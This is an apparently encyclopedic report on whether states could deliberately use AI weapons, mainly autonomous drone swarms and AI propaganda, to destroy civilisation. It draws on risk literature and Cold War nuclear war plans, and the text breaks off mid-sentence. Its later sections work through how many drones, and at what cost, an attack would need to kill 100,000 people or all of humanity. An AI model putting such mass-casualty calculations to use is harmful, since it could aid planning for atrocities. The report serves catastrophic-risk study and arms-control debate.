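# Deliberate Use of AI Weapons by States to Destroy Civilisation

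## What would count as ending civilisation, and which AI weapons are meant

The deliberate use of AI weapons by states to destroy civilisation is a hypothetical scenario in which a government deliberately uses artificial intelligence (AI) against other societies, and the damage grows until it threatens civilisation as a whole or the human species. The weapons usually discussed are swarms of drones that find and attack people without a pilot, and AI systems that produce propaganda and false information on a large scale. No state is known to have attempted this. The idea belongs mainly to the study of global catastrophic risks, which are events that could kill a large part of humanity or end its prospects. This field took shape in the 2000s.

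How plausible the idea is depends heavily on what "destroy civilisation" means. A war that kills five million people, one that leaves most countries unable to feed themselves and one that leaves nobody alive are very different events. Evidence that AI weapons could kill five million people is not evidence that they could cause the other two outcomes.

### Four kinds of disaster

A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least millions of people across several regions of the world, though authors set different lower limits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited an influential 2008 collection of essays on the subject, gave two reference points. According to the summary on the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* page, an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not qualify, but an influenza pandemic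 that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would, even if some region escaped unharmed. The editors saw no need to set an exact threshold between the two. Readers have often taken 10 million deaths as the threshold anyway, as Baum (2009) did in his review of the book.

*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) defines a global catastrophe more precisely, as an event or series of directly connected events that kills at least one million people within a span of minutes to several years, across at least several regions. Maas and colleagues set a precise threshold because scenarios with military AI may project deaths in the hundreds of thousands or low millions, near that threshold, whereas many of the other disasters studied in the field would kill hundreds of millions and clearly qualify. A drone war that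 killed three million people on two continents would be a global catastrophe under their definition, but it would be an open case under Bostrom and Ćirković's. If all three million deaths occurred in one country, the war would not meet Maas and colleagues' definition, because the deaths would not span several regions.

Civilisational collapse is the lasting loss, across most of the world, of the states, industry and food systems that keep billions alive, with some people surviving. The Second World War killed tens of millions on several continents and was a global catastrophe. It was not a collapse, because even the defeated countries had working governments and factories again within a decade or so. The fall of one region, however complete, does not count either. The end of Roman rule in western Europe, for example, left the states of Persia, India and China intact. Worldwide collapse has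 never happened, so any example must be hypothetical.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The idea comes from Bostrom, who in 2002 defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord shortened this to a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) points out that both definitions also cover outcomes short of extinction, such as a collapse from which society never recovers, permanent stagnation or a permanent dystopia.

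An existential catastrophe differs from a collapse in being permanent. Suppose a nuclear war destroyed governments and farming across most of the world, but tens of millions of people survived and their descendants had cities and science again five centuries later. That would be a collapse. If the descendants never rebuilt, it would be an existential catastrophe without extinction, which is the death of every human being. Nobody alive in the first decades after the war could tell which of the two had happened.

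Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also use Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, a situation that may not itself be an existential risk but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might leave plenty of survivors but still push the countries in it to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to invent worse ones. Someone who thinks drones could never kill everyone can therefore still believe they add to the risk of extinction by making a great-power war more likely.

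Lasting tyranny is a different outcome from the destruction of civilisation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how a small group with control of AI surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons might lock in its rule, perhaps for good, and counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe. But such a regime would keep its subjects alive and its industry running, so this report does not cover whether one could arise and last.

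### The weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish broadcaster A News explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a human at a remote station chooses the target and fires. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI. Maas and colleagues place weapons on a spectrum from automatic to autonomous and note that torpedoes were already homing on sound during the Second World War. Dozens of navies have for years relied on guns that shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. Those weapons work at sea, where there is little else to mistake for a target. Militaries hope that AI can tell one object from another in a crowded scene on land.

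Governments have argued for more than a decade over how to define a lethal autonomous weapon system. The *Rolling text* of December 2025, a draft from the UN's expert group on the subject, the GGE on LAWS, describes it as one or more weapons combined with other technology that together can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in. A weapon still counts if a human set the parameters of the target beforehand, or if an army can use it without killing anyone, for instance to wreck equipment. An earlier draft listed only "select" and "engage", and *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament talks, describes the controversy over the word "identify". Each task added to the list of those a machine must perform alone leaves fewer weapons inside the definition.

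In September 2026 the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a non-binding text, Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that states had weakened it in the final hours. The wording that the Greek outlet InfoCom gives in *ΟΗΕ* (2026) keeps the three tasks and covers both single weapons and several acting together. Shortly before the adoption, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair told delegates that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished a group of targets that soldiers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation, from a category of targets within which the machine chooses. A weapon sent to destroy any tank it comes across would belong to the class.

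A drone swarm consists of many drones that coordinate with one another, with no operator flying each one. A swarm is not necessarily autonomous in the sense above, since the drones may coordinate their own flight but wait for a human to approve each strike. Writers on catastrophic risk worry about swarms whose drones both coordinate themselves and choose whom to attack. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022), citing the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, says there is a strong case for calling armed swarms of this type weapons of mass destruction. The threshold for that label is far below global catastrophe. A weapon could meet it by killing several thousand people in one city, hundreds of times fewer than a million.

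Information warfare means organised efforts by a state to change what people in another society believe, trust or can find out. Its methods include outright lies, true material arranged to mislead, impersonation of trusted sources, and interference with accurate news. The target is the society's information ecosystem, meaning the media, platforms, institutions and AI systems through which it learns what is true. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term without defining it, and describe two kinds of damage from a flood of falsehoods. People may believe some of them, or may come to distrust mainstream accounts in general. Propaganda that a government aims only at its own citizens is not information warfare in this sense, though the same software could produce it.

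AI removes the human labour that used to limit both propaganda and drones. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue any passage it is given, so it can answer questions and write to order. Before these models, a state that wanted to hold persuasive conversations with a million foreigners needed staff who knew the language and could reply to each person, since automated accounts either had humans behind them or ran on crude text generators. A model can write a different message for each reader, can run without breaks and, on Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate, could interact with millions of people at once. For drones, the labour-saving program is an onboard target-recognition system, which has learned from many example images to sort what the camera sees into classes such as "truck" or "person". A drone that recognises its own targets can do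 without the operator's attention that a remote-controlled drone needs, and without a radio link that the enemy can jam.

In each case, the size of an attack no longer depends on how many trained people a state can assign to it. But sending another thousand messages costs almost nothing, while a state must still build another thousand drones and get them to the target. Messages, unlike explosives, also kill nobody directly, so information warfare could destroy a society only through what people then did or failed to do.

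AI might also help a state design pathogens or break into the computers that run power grids. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss both, and think an engineered pandemic could threaten humanity's existence. This report does not count biological weapons as AI weapons, because they raise separate questions about contagion and containment. Cyberattacks matter here mainly because they could widen a war that began in some other way.

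### Where the idea comes from

In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Their manifesto contained most of the argument people now make about AI, that states own the weapon, use it on purpose in a war, and cause consequences far beyond anything they wanted.

AI came into the discussion through arms control. In 2015 a large group of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and in 2017 the founders of more than a hundred robotics and AI companies wrote to the United Nations with similar concerns. The signatories feared an arms race and weapons cheap enough for dictators and terrorists to use against civilians, but they did not claim that autonomous weapons would end civilisation.

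Maas and colleagues found in 2023 that researchers on existential risk had, with few exceptions, paid little attention to the military uses of AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen list the sources of risk in Ord's book as natural events, nuclear weapons, biology, environmental damage, AI whose aims conflict with those of humanity, and unknown future dangers. The list has no separate entry for a state that attacks with AI weapons.

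General surveys of AI risk combined the two lines of thought. Whittlestone and Clarke opened their list of harms with more lethal weapons and faster escalation. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety divided catastrophic AI risks into four groups by cause. Malicious use covers intentional harm, and the AI race covers competition that pushes countries and companies into dangerous choices. Organisational risks are accidents in the organisations that build and run AI, and rogue AIs are systems their makers cannot control.

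The survey treats AI propaganda as malicious use, but it discusses autonomous weapons chiefly under the AI race. It argues that such weapons let leaders go to war without risking their own soldiers, that the pace of combat then presses armies to hand over more decisions to machines, and that a false alarm between automated forces could set off a "flash war" too fast for anyone to stop. It states that the existence of autonomous weapons is "not necessarily a catastrophe in itself", and its fictional story of an automated war begins with a malfunction. It describes leaders who run such risks as gambling rather than wishing to destroy. In its example, commanders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons if they build them, and a 99 per cent chance of losing a war if they do not, might rationally choose to build them.

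Those percentages are illustrations, and the survey, which was written for a wide audience, describes possibilities without estimating how likely they are. It is therefore good evidence that serious researchers have the danger in mind, but rather weak evidence that the danger is large. It discusses the parts of the full claim but does not work through their combination, in which a state sets out to destroy another society with drones or propaganda and brings down civilisation by doing so.

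### The claim in five steps

Put together, the claim is a chain:

1. A state intends great destruction.
2. It has the means to cause it, in the form of autonomous weapons, information warfare or both.
3. The attack spreads beyond its first victims, or the conflict escalates, meaning that it grows in violence or scope whether or not anyone chose that.
4. Societies collapse across most of the world.
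5. No one survives, or the survivors never recover.

A global catastrophe can occur at the second or third step. The fourth is civilisational collapse, and only the fifth is an existential catastrophe. Each step needs its own kind of evidence. What governments wanted in past wars is relevant to the first step, and factory output and weapon performance are relevant to the second. Neither kind of evidence helps much in judging whether scattered survivors could farm, which matters for the later steps.

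The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If each of the five steps had an even chance, the probability of the whole chain would be one in 32, or about 3 per cent. If each had a one-in-ten chance, it would be one in 100,000. These figures are not estimates, but they show how quickly the probability falls when several uncertain steps must all happen.

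Such a product can also understate the danger. The second step is a good deal more likely given the first, because a government bent on great destruction will work hard to obtain the means, so using the probability of the second step alone would make the product too low. An estimate for the deliberate path also leaves out wars that both states meant to keep limited. Such a war could still reach the third step, and from there the danger would be much the same.

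## What it means for a state to do this deliberately

The chain begins with a state that intends great destruction, and that can mean at least four things:

1. The state wants everyone dead.
2. It wants to destroy one society and accepts any wider harm.
3. It threatens destruction in order to deter an attack, the attack comes anyway, and it carries out the threat.
4. It uses a weapon for a limited aim and misjudges how far the damage will reach.

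### Four grades of intent

A doomsday cult that won control of a nuclear-armed country and kept it long enough to fire the missiles would clearly be acting deliberately. The example is hypothetical because historians know of no government that wanted everyone dead.

Governments have often wanted to destroy a single society. Rome razed Carthage in 146 BC and sold the survivors as slaves, with little harm to anyone else. A nuclear attack can also harm people outside the target society, because fallout spreads. In the 1950s the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, drew up a study that listed "population" as a target in its own right in Moscow, Leningrad and other cities. In Fox News' *Declassified Cold War files reveal America's extensive nuclear target list*, the historian William Burr said that "people as such, not specific industrial activities, were to be destroyed". The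 planners also expected their tactics to expose "friendly forces and people" to deadly fallout, according to UNIAN's *U.S. declassifies list of Cold War nuclear targets in USSR*.

How much of the destruction is deliberate depends on what the attacker foresaw. English criminal law lets a jury find that someone intended a result if he knew it was virtually certain, even if he did not desire it. By that standard, a leader who orders the destruction of one country, knowing that the rest of civilisation will almost certainly collapse too, destroys civilisation deliberately. If he thinks a wider collapse is only possible, he is reckless about it, and deliberately destroys only the country he attacks.

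A state that relies on deterrence hopes never to carry out its threat. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) describes a June 1964 review of US war plans, which included an option to retaliate so heavily that the Soviet Union would cease to be a leading industrial country or even a "viable" society. A president would use that option only after the threat had failed to deter, but using it would still be deliberate, since people made the plan, kept it ready and gave the order. It would be deliberate even if a false alarm led the president to destroy a society in response to an attack that never happened.

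It is harder for outsiders to recognise when a state has misjudged how far the damage from an attack would reach. In June 2017 a destructive computer program, NotPetya, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and did billions of dollars of damage. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. Ukraine was evidently the target, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the attackers misjudged the spread or did not care about it. Nuclear planners also misjudged the harm their weapons would do. Burr (2023) reports that they usually measured destruction by blast, and that a 1969 study acknowledged its death estimates were too low because they left out radiation and mass fires. A president who relied on such estimates to order an attack would have killed many more people than his advisers had told him to expect.

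If a limited attack of this kind brought down civilisation, the attack would be deliberate but the collapse would not. The attack would still count as misuse, because a government had used the weapon for a harmful purpose. A state destroys civilisation deliberately only if it wants that outcome, knows that its actions are practically certain to cause it, or carries out a threat to cause it.

### The argument from leaders' self-interest

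The main reason for thinking that no state would do this is a short argument:

1. Leaders want to survive and to rule.
2. An attack that ended civilisation would destroy them and everything they ruled.
3. So they will not order one.

General Leon Johnson made much the same case to President Kennedy in September 1963, saying that in a nuclear stalemate "nuclear war is impossible if rational men control governments". Johnson directed the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret body that estimated the results of nuclear war for the president. The Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, was sceptical. He said that if each side felt sure the other would never use nuclear weapons, one of them would be tempted to push the other too far. Rusk was worried about unintended escalation, so his objection does not contradict Johnson's point about what leaders want.

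The argument that rulers would not want to destroy civilisation is fairly strong even for the worst of them, because a ruler who wants to control the world needs people in it. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) think it overwhelmingly likely that Hitler or Stalin would have tried to bring the entire globe under totalitarian control, given the means and the opportunity.

But a leader who faces certain defeat may no longer expect to survive or rule. In March 1945, weeks before his suicide, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's bridges, factories and utilities. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, worked against the order, and many officers and local officials ignored it. The self-interest of the people who would have had to carry out the order protected Germany when Hitler's no longer did. The argument should therefore cover everyone whose cooperation an attack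 requires, since a leader's generals usually have families to protect even when he has nothing to lose.

A leader who wants to survive may still sacrifice a great deal to pursue genocide. Between May and July 1944, while its armies were retreating in the east, Germany deported more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary, most of them to their deaths at Auschwitz. The deportations did nothing to save the regime. But genocidal governments have wanted their own people to flourish after the killing. Their aims can explain the destruction of one society, and perhaps of several, but give no reason to destroy civilisation as a whole.

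### What American war plans projected

Even if a civilisation-ending attack would destroy the state that launched it, that may restrain nobody, because leaders act on what they believe. US nuclear planning between 1955 and 1962 shows how far beliefs could differ from the facts. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group's *Briefing of WSEG Report No. 12* gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, an assessment of the 1955 plans. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) summarises the reports of Johnson's subcommittee. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets, 104 Million* (2011) covers a report that the Joint Chiefs wrote during the Berlin crisis of 1961.

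| Date | What the planners assessed | Projected deaths from US attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | US atomic attacks under current plans | 60 million in the Soviet bloc | Weapons Systems Evaluation Group |
| 1958 | Imagined US reply to a Soviet attack in 1961 | 196 million in the Soviet-Chinese bloc within 30 days | National Security Archive |
| 1959 | Imagined US reply to a Soviet attack in 1962 | 96 million in the Soviet Union | National Security Archive |
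| June 1961 | Full attack under the actual war plan | 108 million in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China, 2.6 million in Poland | Unredacted |
| July 1961 | Imagined US reply to a Soviet attack in 1963 | 67 million in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China within a month | National Security Archive |

The subcommittee's reports analysed imaginary wars, and the Archive warns against reading them as war plans. The June 1961 figures were based on the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, which combined the nuclear plans of the air force, navy and army. All of these numbers are uncertain. The 1955 figure assumes that every bomb arrived, which the briefing officer called the study's most unrealistic assumption. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, recalled a Joint Chiefs estimate of about 600 million deaths, including fallout deaths in neutral and allied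 countries. Burr notes that researchers have not found the document containing that estimate. Maas and colleagues give 285 million for the 1962 plan, well above the Joint Chiefs' June 1961 total.

About three billion people were alive in 1961. The Joint Chiefs' estimate of deaths in the Soviet Union and China is about 7 per cent of that number, and Ellsberg's is about 20 per cent. Either would have been a global catastrophe. The planners did not count the effects of smoke in the upper atmosphere, which scientists did not study seriously until later, so the true toll might have been far higher.

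The planners did not have to hate humanity to produce these numbers. Unredacted traces the death toll largely to routine procedure. The planners wanted 95 per cent certainty of destroying the targets that most threatened the United States, so they assigned more than one weapon to some of them. According to the National Security Archive, the plan would have used three 80-kiloton weapons on a Russian city the size of Nagasaki, which a single 20-kiloton bomb had devastated. Most of the Polish dead would have been bystanders killed in strikes on Soviet air defences. The plan would also have struck China, which had no nuclear weapons yet and was not involved in the dispute over Berlin.

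In its 1958 report, the subcommittee imagined a war that killed 50 million of 179 million Americans, and still concluded that "the balance of strength would be on the side of the United States". By officials' definition, the United States would "prevail" in such a war if it survived as a nation while its enemies lost the will and ability to fight. The subcommittee did not report until 1963 that neither country could escape very severe damage, even if the United States struck first.

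Knowledge of the likely toll did restrain people. Eisenhower spoke of a "human limit" to the devastation people could endure, and reportedly said that the first SIOP frightened the devil out of him. In 1962 the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, advised Kennedy against building a force capable of a first strike, because surviving Soviet missiles could still kill roughly 50 million Americans. Kennedy agreed. This restraint fits the argument from self-interest. But Eisenhower signed the plan that frightened him, and later versions kept an option to strike first on warning of an attack. No president came to the point of ordering such a strike, so the record shows that governments will prepare for one, but not whether they would have carried it out.

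### The doomsday machine and Perimeter

Leaders' self-interest offers no protection once they no longer control the decision. Around 1960, the strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme case, a "doomsday machine" consisting of a computer connected to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the Earth. If an enemy attacked the United States, the machine would go off by itself and nobody could stop it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Kahn also described a more ambitious version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, whose owner would announce in advance which lesser provocations would set it off, according to a summary from the Hudson Institute.

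Such a machine would solve a problem with deterrence. An enemy may doubt that a president would kill hundreds of millions of people after his own country had already lost, and the machine would remove that doubt by leaving the president no choice. Kahn used the idea to criticise strategists who saw no options between surrender and the end of the world, and he thought nobody would ever build one. A state that did build one would be making a deliberate threat without wanting anyone dead. A faulty sensor could still trigger the machine and kill everyone, but those deaths would be accidental.

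The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, informally the Dead Hand, that people often compare with Kahn's machine. Its existence is well attested. Colonel Valery Yarynich of the Soviet rocket forces worked on it, and an opinion article about him in West Hawaii Today (2012) describes a "partially automatic" system for launching intercontinental missiles in retaliation if a nuclear attack had killed the leaders in the Kremlin. Perimeter would have fired the ordinary Soviet missile force and, unlike Kahn's machine, had no special bombs meant to destroy the Earth.

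Outsiders are less certain how automatic Perimeter was, and in particular whether a human crew had to take the last step. Much of what they know comes from former officers. The Soviet record of nuclear accidents has a similar weakness. Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, describes that record as fragmentary and says most of the information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) called Perimeter an "alleged" doomsday system, and passed on a claim in *Wired* that it was still operating.

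People also disagree about its purpose. According to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another former Soviet insider, Zheleznyakov, told *Wired* that the system existed to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who saw a possible attack would feel less pressure to fire at once if he knew that retaliation would follow even after his death. Perimeter's secrecy gives this account some support, since a threat the Americans had never heard of could not deter them. But the Soviet military kept nearly everything secret, and both men had reason to present their work as a safeguard.

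If they were right, Perimeter made self-interest a better protection, because it gave a frightened leader time to wait. But Perimeter still shows that a state can arrange to retaliate after its government has been destroyed. Britain does something similar without automation. Each prime minister writes sealed letters telling the commanders of the nuclear submarines what to do if an attack has wiped out the government. A leader who decides in advance may be dead before anyone acts on the decision, so his wish to survive cannot stop it.

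### Who wants extinction, and who could cause it

Some people want humanity to die out. Kallenborn and Ackerman define existential terrorism as action by a non-state group or individual that might cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation, whether or not they intend it. The best-known group to practise it was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader wanted to start an apocalyptic war and emerge from it as a new Christ. After running unsuccessfully for parliament, the cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands.

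Kallenborn and Ackerman find three sets of beliefs that could lead a group this far. Some groups believe a corrupt world must end before a better one can begin. Some extreme environmentalists see humanity as a disease of the planet. A strict form of negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about reducing suffering, could imply that painlessly ending all human life would be a kindness, though no violent group is known to have adopted it. Many groups with such beliefs still want survivors. The American group RISE planned to kill humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries, so it could not use any method that left the planet uninhabitable. The Gaia Liberation Front, which calls humankind a "virus" and a "cancer" in its manifesto, comes closer to wanting everyone dead.

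None of them had anything like the means, and Kallenborn and Ackerman give a reason to expect this. Among eight billion people, a few almost certainly want to end the world, but a lone individual can hardly do it. A group has a better chance, but most of its members must share the motive, which few ideologies supply. A state has money, laboratories and armies because millions of people work for it, but nearly all of them want to live. A government that announced its wish for extinction would soon run out of people willing to help.

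A group might get round this by provoking states into using their own weapons. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider a "false-flag" attack, in which terrorists strike one nuclear power and plant evidence that a rival did it, perhaps using faked video. Governments would then fire missiles in a war that only the terrorists wanted. But the plan works only if relations are already close to breaking and leaders react as the terrorists need. Kallenborn and Ackerman rate the overall likelihood of terrorism causing existential harm as extremely low in the near to medium term, but note that AI may lower the barriers considerably.

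Cheaper AI weapons would let small groups kill more people. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin treats the spread of such weapons as a separate danger from war between states, because each new owner is another possible source of disaster. Martin still rates war as the bigger threat and expects biological weapons and cyberattacks to matter sooner than autonomous drones, but says these ratings rest on intuition. Maas and colleagues doubt that terrorists could scale a drone attack up to a global catastrophe, or prepare one of that size undetected. Even with cheap drones, a group that wanted to kill millions would need factories, storage and launch sites on a scale that only states and large companies now have.

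The more worrying change may be inside governments, where a leader would need fewer people to cooperate. Speer and the local officials could frustrate Hitler's order in 1945 because it needed thousands of people to carry it out. A swarm that chose its own targets would need a much smaller crew, and the workers who built the drones would not have to know what the government meant to do with them. A leader who wanted to destroy a particular people, or who no longer cared what happened after his own defeat, could therefore find enough participants more easily, though this would not give any leader a reason to destroy civilisation.

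## How many people drone swarms could kill

Some writers call armed drone swarms weapons of mass destruction, mainly because so few people could operate a very large one. An army needs about ten times as many soldiers to shoot ten times as many people, but the same small crew could launch ten times as many drones. Soldiers also sometimes refuse to kill civilians, which drones cannot do. An attacker could set drones to target members of one group by their faces or clothing, whereas a nuclear bomb kills everyone near it.

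The Rwandan genocide of 1994 shows how much labour mass killing can take. In about a hundred days, at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, were murdered, often with machetes and clubs. The political scientist Scott Straus has estimated that around 200,000 people took part, which means each killed only a few victims on average. A government with a large enough drone swarm would not need to recruit so many killers. But Rwanda's leaders found them within weeks, and human drone pilots do not always refuse to kill civilians they can see on a screen. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had committed the crime against humanity of murder by hunting civilians with drones around the Ukrainian city of Kherson. Autonomy would matter most to a government whose soldiers would not obey, or one that wanted to kill more people than its soldiers could reach.

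Analysts disagree about what a weapon of mass destruction is. Seth Carus found 20 definitions in use within the US government alone. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, instead gave three reasons why governments treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons differently from other weapons: they can kill far more people, they kill civilians and soldiers alike, and they work by unusual means such as disease or radiation.

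Kallenborn applied these tests to swarms that are both armed and fully autonomous. Such a swarm could kill enough people, because an attacker can keep adding drones. It would kill civilians and soldiers alike, because software in 2020 could not reliably distinguish a soldier with a rifle from a farmer with a rake. It would not kill by unusual means, since drones carry ordinary bullets and explosives. Kallenborn still counts these swarms as weapons of mass destruction, though he thinks they are less lethal than traditional ones. He does not count swarms whose targets a human chooses.

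Software that confuses soldiers holding rifles with farmers holding rakes, as Kallenborn describes, will also confuse one ethnic group with another, which makes it harder to target people by group. But a government bent on genocide may not mind killing some of the wrong people, so crude software could be good enough. In The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's New Weapon of Mass Destruction*, Kallenborn warns that swarms may attract "particularly nefarious states" as "genocidal weapons".

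Whether drone swarms could kill a given number of people depends on how many drones the attack would take, whether a state could build that many, and how many would reach their targets. An attacker's ability to keep adding drones proves little, because enough of almost any weapon will kill any number of people.

### *Slaughterbots* and its critics

The idea reached the public through *Slaughterbots*, a short film from November 2017. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made it with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of new technology. In the film, a company unveils tiny drones that recognise faces and kill people one by one, and unknown attackers soon use them against politicians and students. The film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, according to Kallenborn.

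Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, answered the film a month later. In the summary on the website of his think tank, CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called it effective propaganda but a poor argument for a ban. He accepted that the basic technology existed. His objection, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes, was that the story depends on four further assumptions:

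- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defences against them.
- Governments cannot keep such weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

Russell replied with three colleagues from the Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), a blog post, reprints part of their answer. They argued that, as a logical consequence of autonomy, "essentially unlimited numbers can be launched by a small number of people". They also noted that the Switchblade, a small American anti-personnel drone, was already in mass production. According to the futurist Alexey Turchin's summary in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, they added that countries may have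 an incentive to build large drone armies, that defence is difficult, and that terrorists could obtain the drones.

Scharre's two assumptions about terrorists do not apply to a state, because it does not have to steal its own weapons and has the staff to coordinate an attack. His assumptions about mass production and defence remain, and logic alone cannot settle them. The Switchblade was a rather weak example, since a soldier using one chooses the target and can call off the strike.

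Russell likewise told Breaking Defense that a working prototype was already possible and that mass production was the barrier, so he wants a ban with factory inspections. Scharre told the same reporter that the more dangerous small drones become, the more people will invest in stopping them.

### What it would cost to kill 100,000 people

Aguirre has put a price on an attack that kills a large part of a city. As Maas and colleagues report, he assumes that each drone costs $100 and that half of them succeed, and he doubles the cost to cover delivery. The calculation is:

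cost = deaths × price per drone × 2 ÷ success rate

For 100,000 deaths, this gives 100,000 × $100 × 2 ÷ 0.5, or $40 million. The attacker would need 200,000 drones and pay $400 per death. Maas and colleagues refer to casualties, which usually include the wounded, but the calculation assumes that every successful drone kills one person.

The price and the success rate are both guesses, and $100 looks low. The essay *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* gives $500 as the price of the small explosive-carrying drones common in recent wars. The table shows the formula's results for both prices.

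| Success rate | Drones needed for 100,000 deaths | Cost at $100 a drone | Cost at $500 a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 111,000 | $22 million | $111 million |
| 50% | 200,000 | $40 million | $200 million |
| 20% | 500,000 | $100 million | $500 million |
| 10% | 1 million | $200 million | $1 billion |
| 1% | 10 million | $2 billion | $10 billion |

Maas and colleagues compare Aguirre's figure with the cost of nuclear weapons. An American B61 bomb costs about $4.9 million. A B-52 bomber costs another $42 million and can carry 20 of them, so the bomber and its load cost $140 million, or $7 million per bomb. A Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs $48.5 million, and estimates for a North Korean warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. If one bomb killed 100,000 people, as the much weaker Hiroshima bomb did, the American bomb would cost about $70 per death and the North Korean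 warhead between $180 and $530. At $400 per death, the swarm is more expensive than the American bomb and within the range for the North Korean warhead.

Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms look less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but not dramatically so. They add that swarms might still appeal to some states because a drone factory needs no uranium or plutonium. The nuclear prices also exclude development costs, which a country without nuclear weapons would have to pay.

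A large state could afford the drones in any row of the table. Even $10 billion is a small part of what the biggest military powers spend each year. The number of drones needed is the harder problem, and it grows quickly as the success rate falls. The success rate would probably fall during the attack, because the first drones would find people outdoors and unaware, while later ones would have to search for people in hiding.

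### What it would cost to kill everyone

In 2018, Turchin extended the calculation to all of humanity. He assumed ten billion people and one drone for each, at $30 per drone, the price of a small camera drone at the time. He called the total of $300 billion insurmountable even for a superpower, and pointed out that the estimate holds only if no drone fails and all of them are already in place.

One drone for each of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today would cost about $250 billion in total at $30 a drone, or $4.2 trillion at $500. If half of the drones failed and delivery doubled the cost, as in Aguirre's example, the higher figure would rise to nearly $17 trillion. The world's governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024.

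Even these larger totals are too low, because they assume that the attacker always knows who is still alive. Suppose that each drone has an even chance of killing the person assigned to it and that the attacker cannot check the result. One drone per person would leave about 4.2 billion survivors, and two would leave 2.1 billion. The attacker would have to send 33 drones to every person, or about 270 billion in all, before the expected number of survivors fell below one. The real figure would be higher, since somebody in a submarine or on a remote island might be beyond the reach of all 33.

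Turchin estimated that mass production could cut the wholesale price of a drone from a little under $10 to about $1.30. He used a standard model of industrial learning in which a thousandfold increase in production makes each unit seven times cheaper, equivalent to a fall of roughly 18 per cent with each doubling of output. He concluded that tens of billions of drones might cost around $100 billion, his rough limit for what a superpower would spend on one weapon.

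The weak point is the curve's starting price. The drones that cost $20 or $30 in 2018 were toys that could not find a person by themselves and had batteries that lasted about ten minutes. If the curve starts from a $500 weapon, of which factories already make millions a year, a thousandfold increase in production cuts the price to about $70, and one drone for each person on Earth then costs almost $600 billion. American prices are higher. In late 2025 the Pentagon planned to pay about $5,000 for each small attack drone at first and hoped to pay $2,300 in later orders.

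Together, the drones would also be very heavy. Turchin assumed each would weigh 100 grams, so a billion would weigh 100,000 tonnes, about as much as a large aircraft carrier, and one for every living person would weigh 830,000 tonnes. Many small attack drones in use today weigh more than a kilogram, which would make the total at least ten times larger. The attacker would have to spread the drones over every inhabited part of the world without anyone stopping it.

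Turchin took the common objections to his scenario seriously and turned each into a condition that would have to hold before swarms could threaten humanity:

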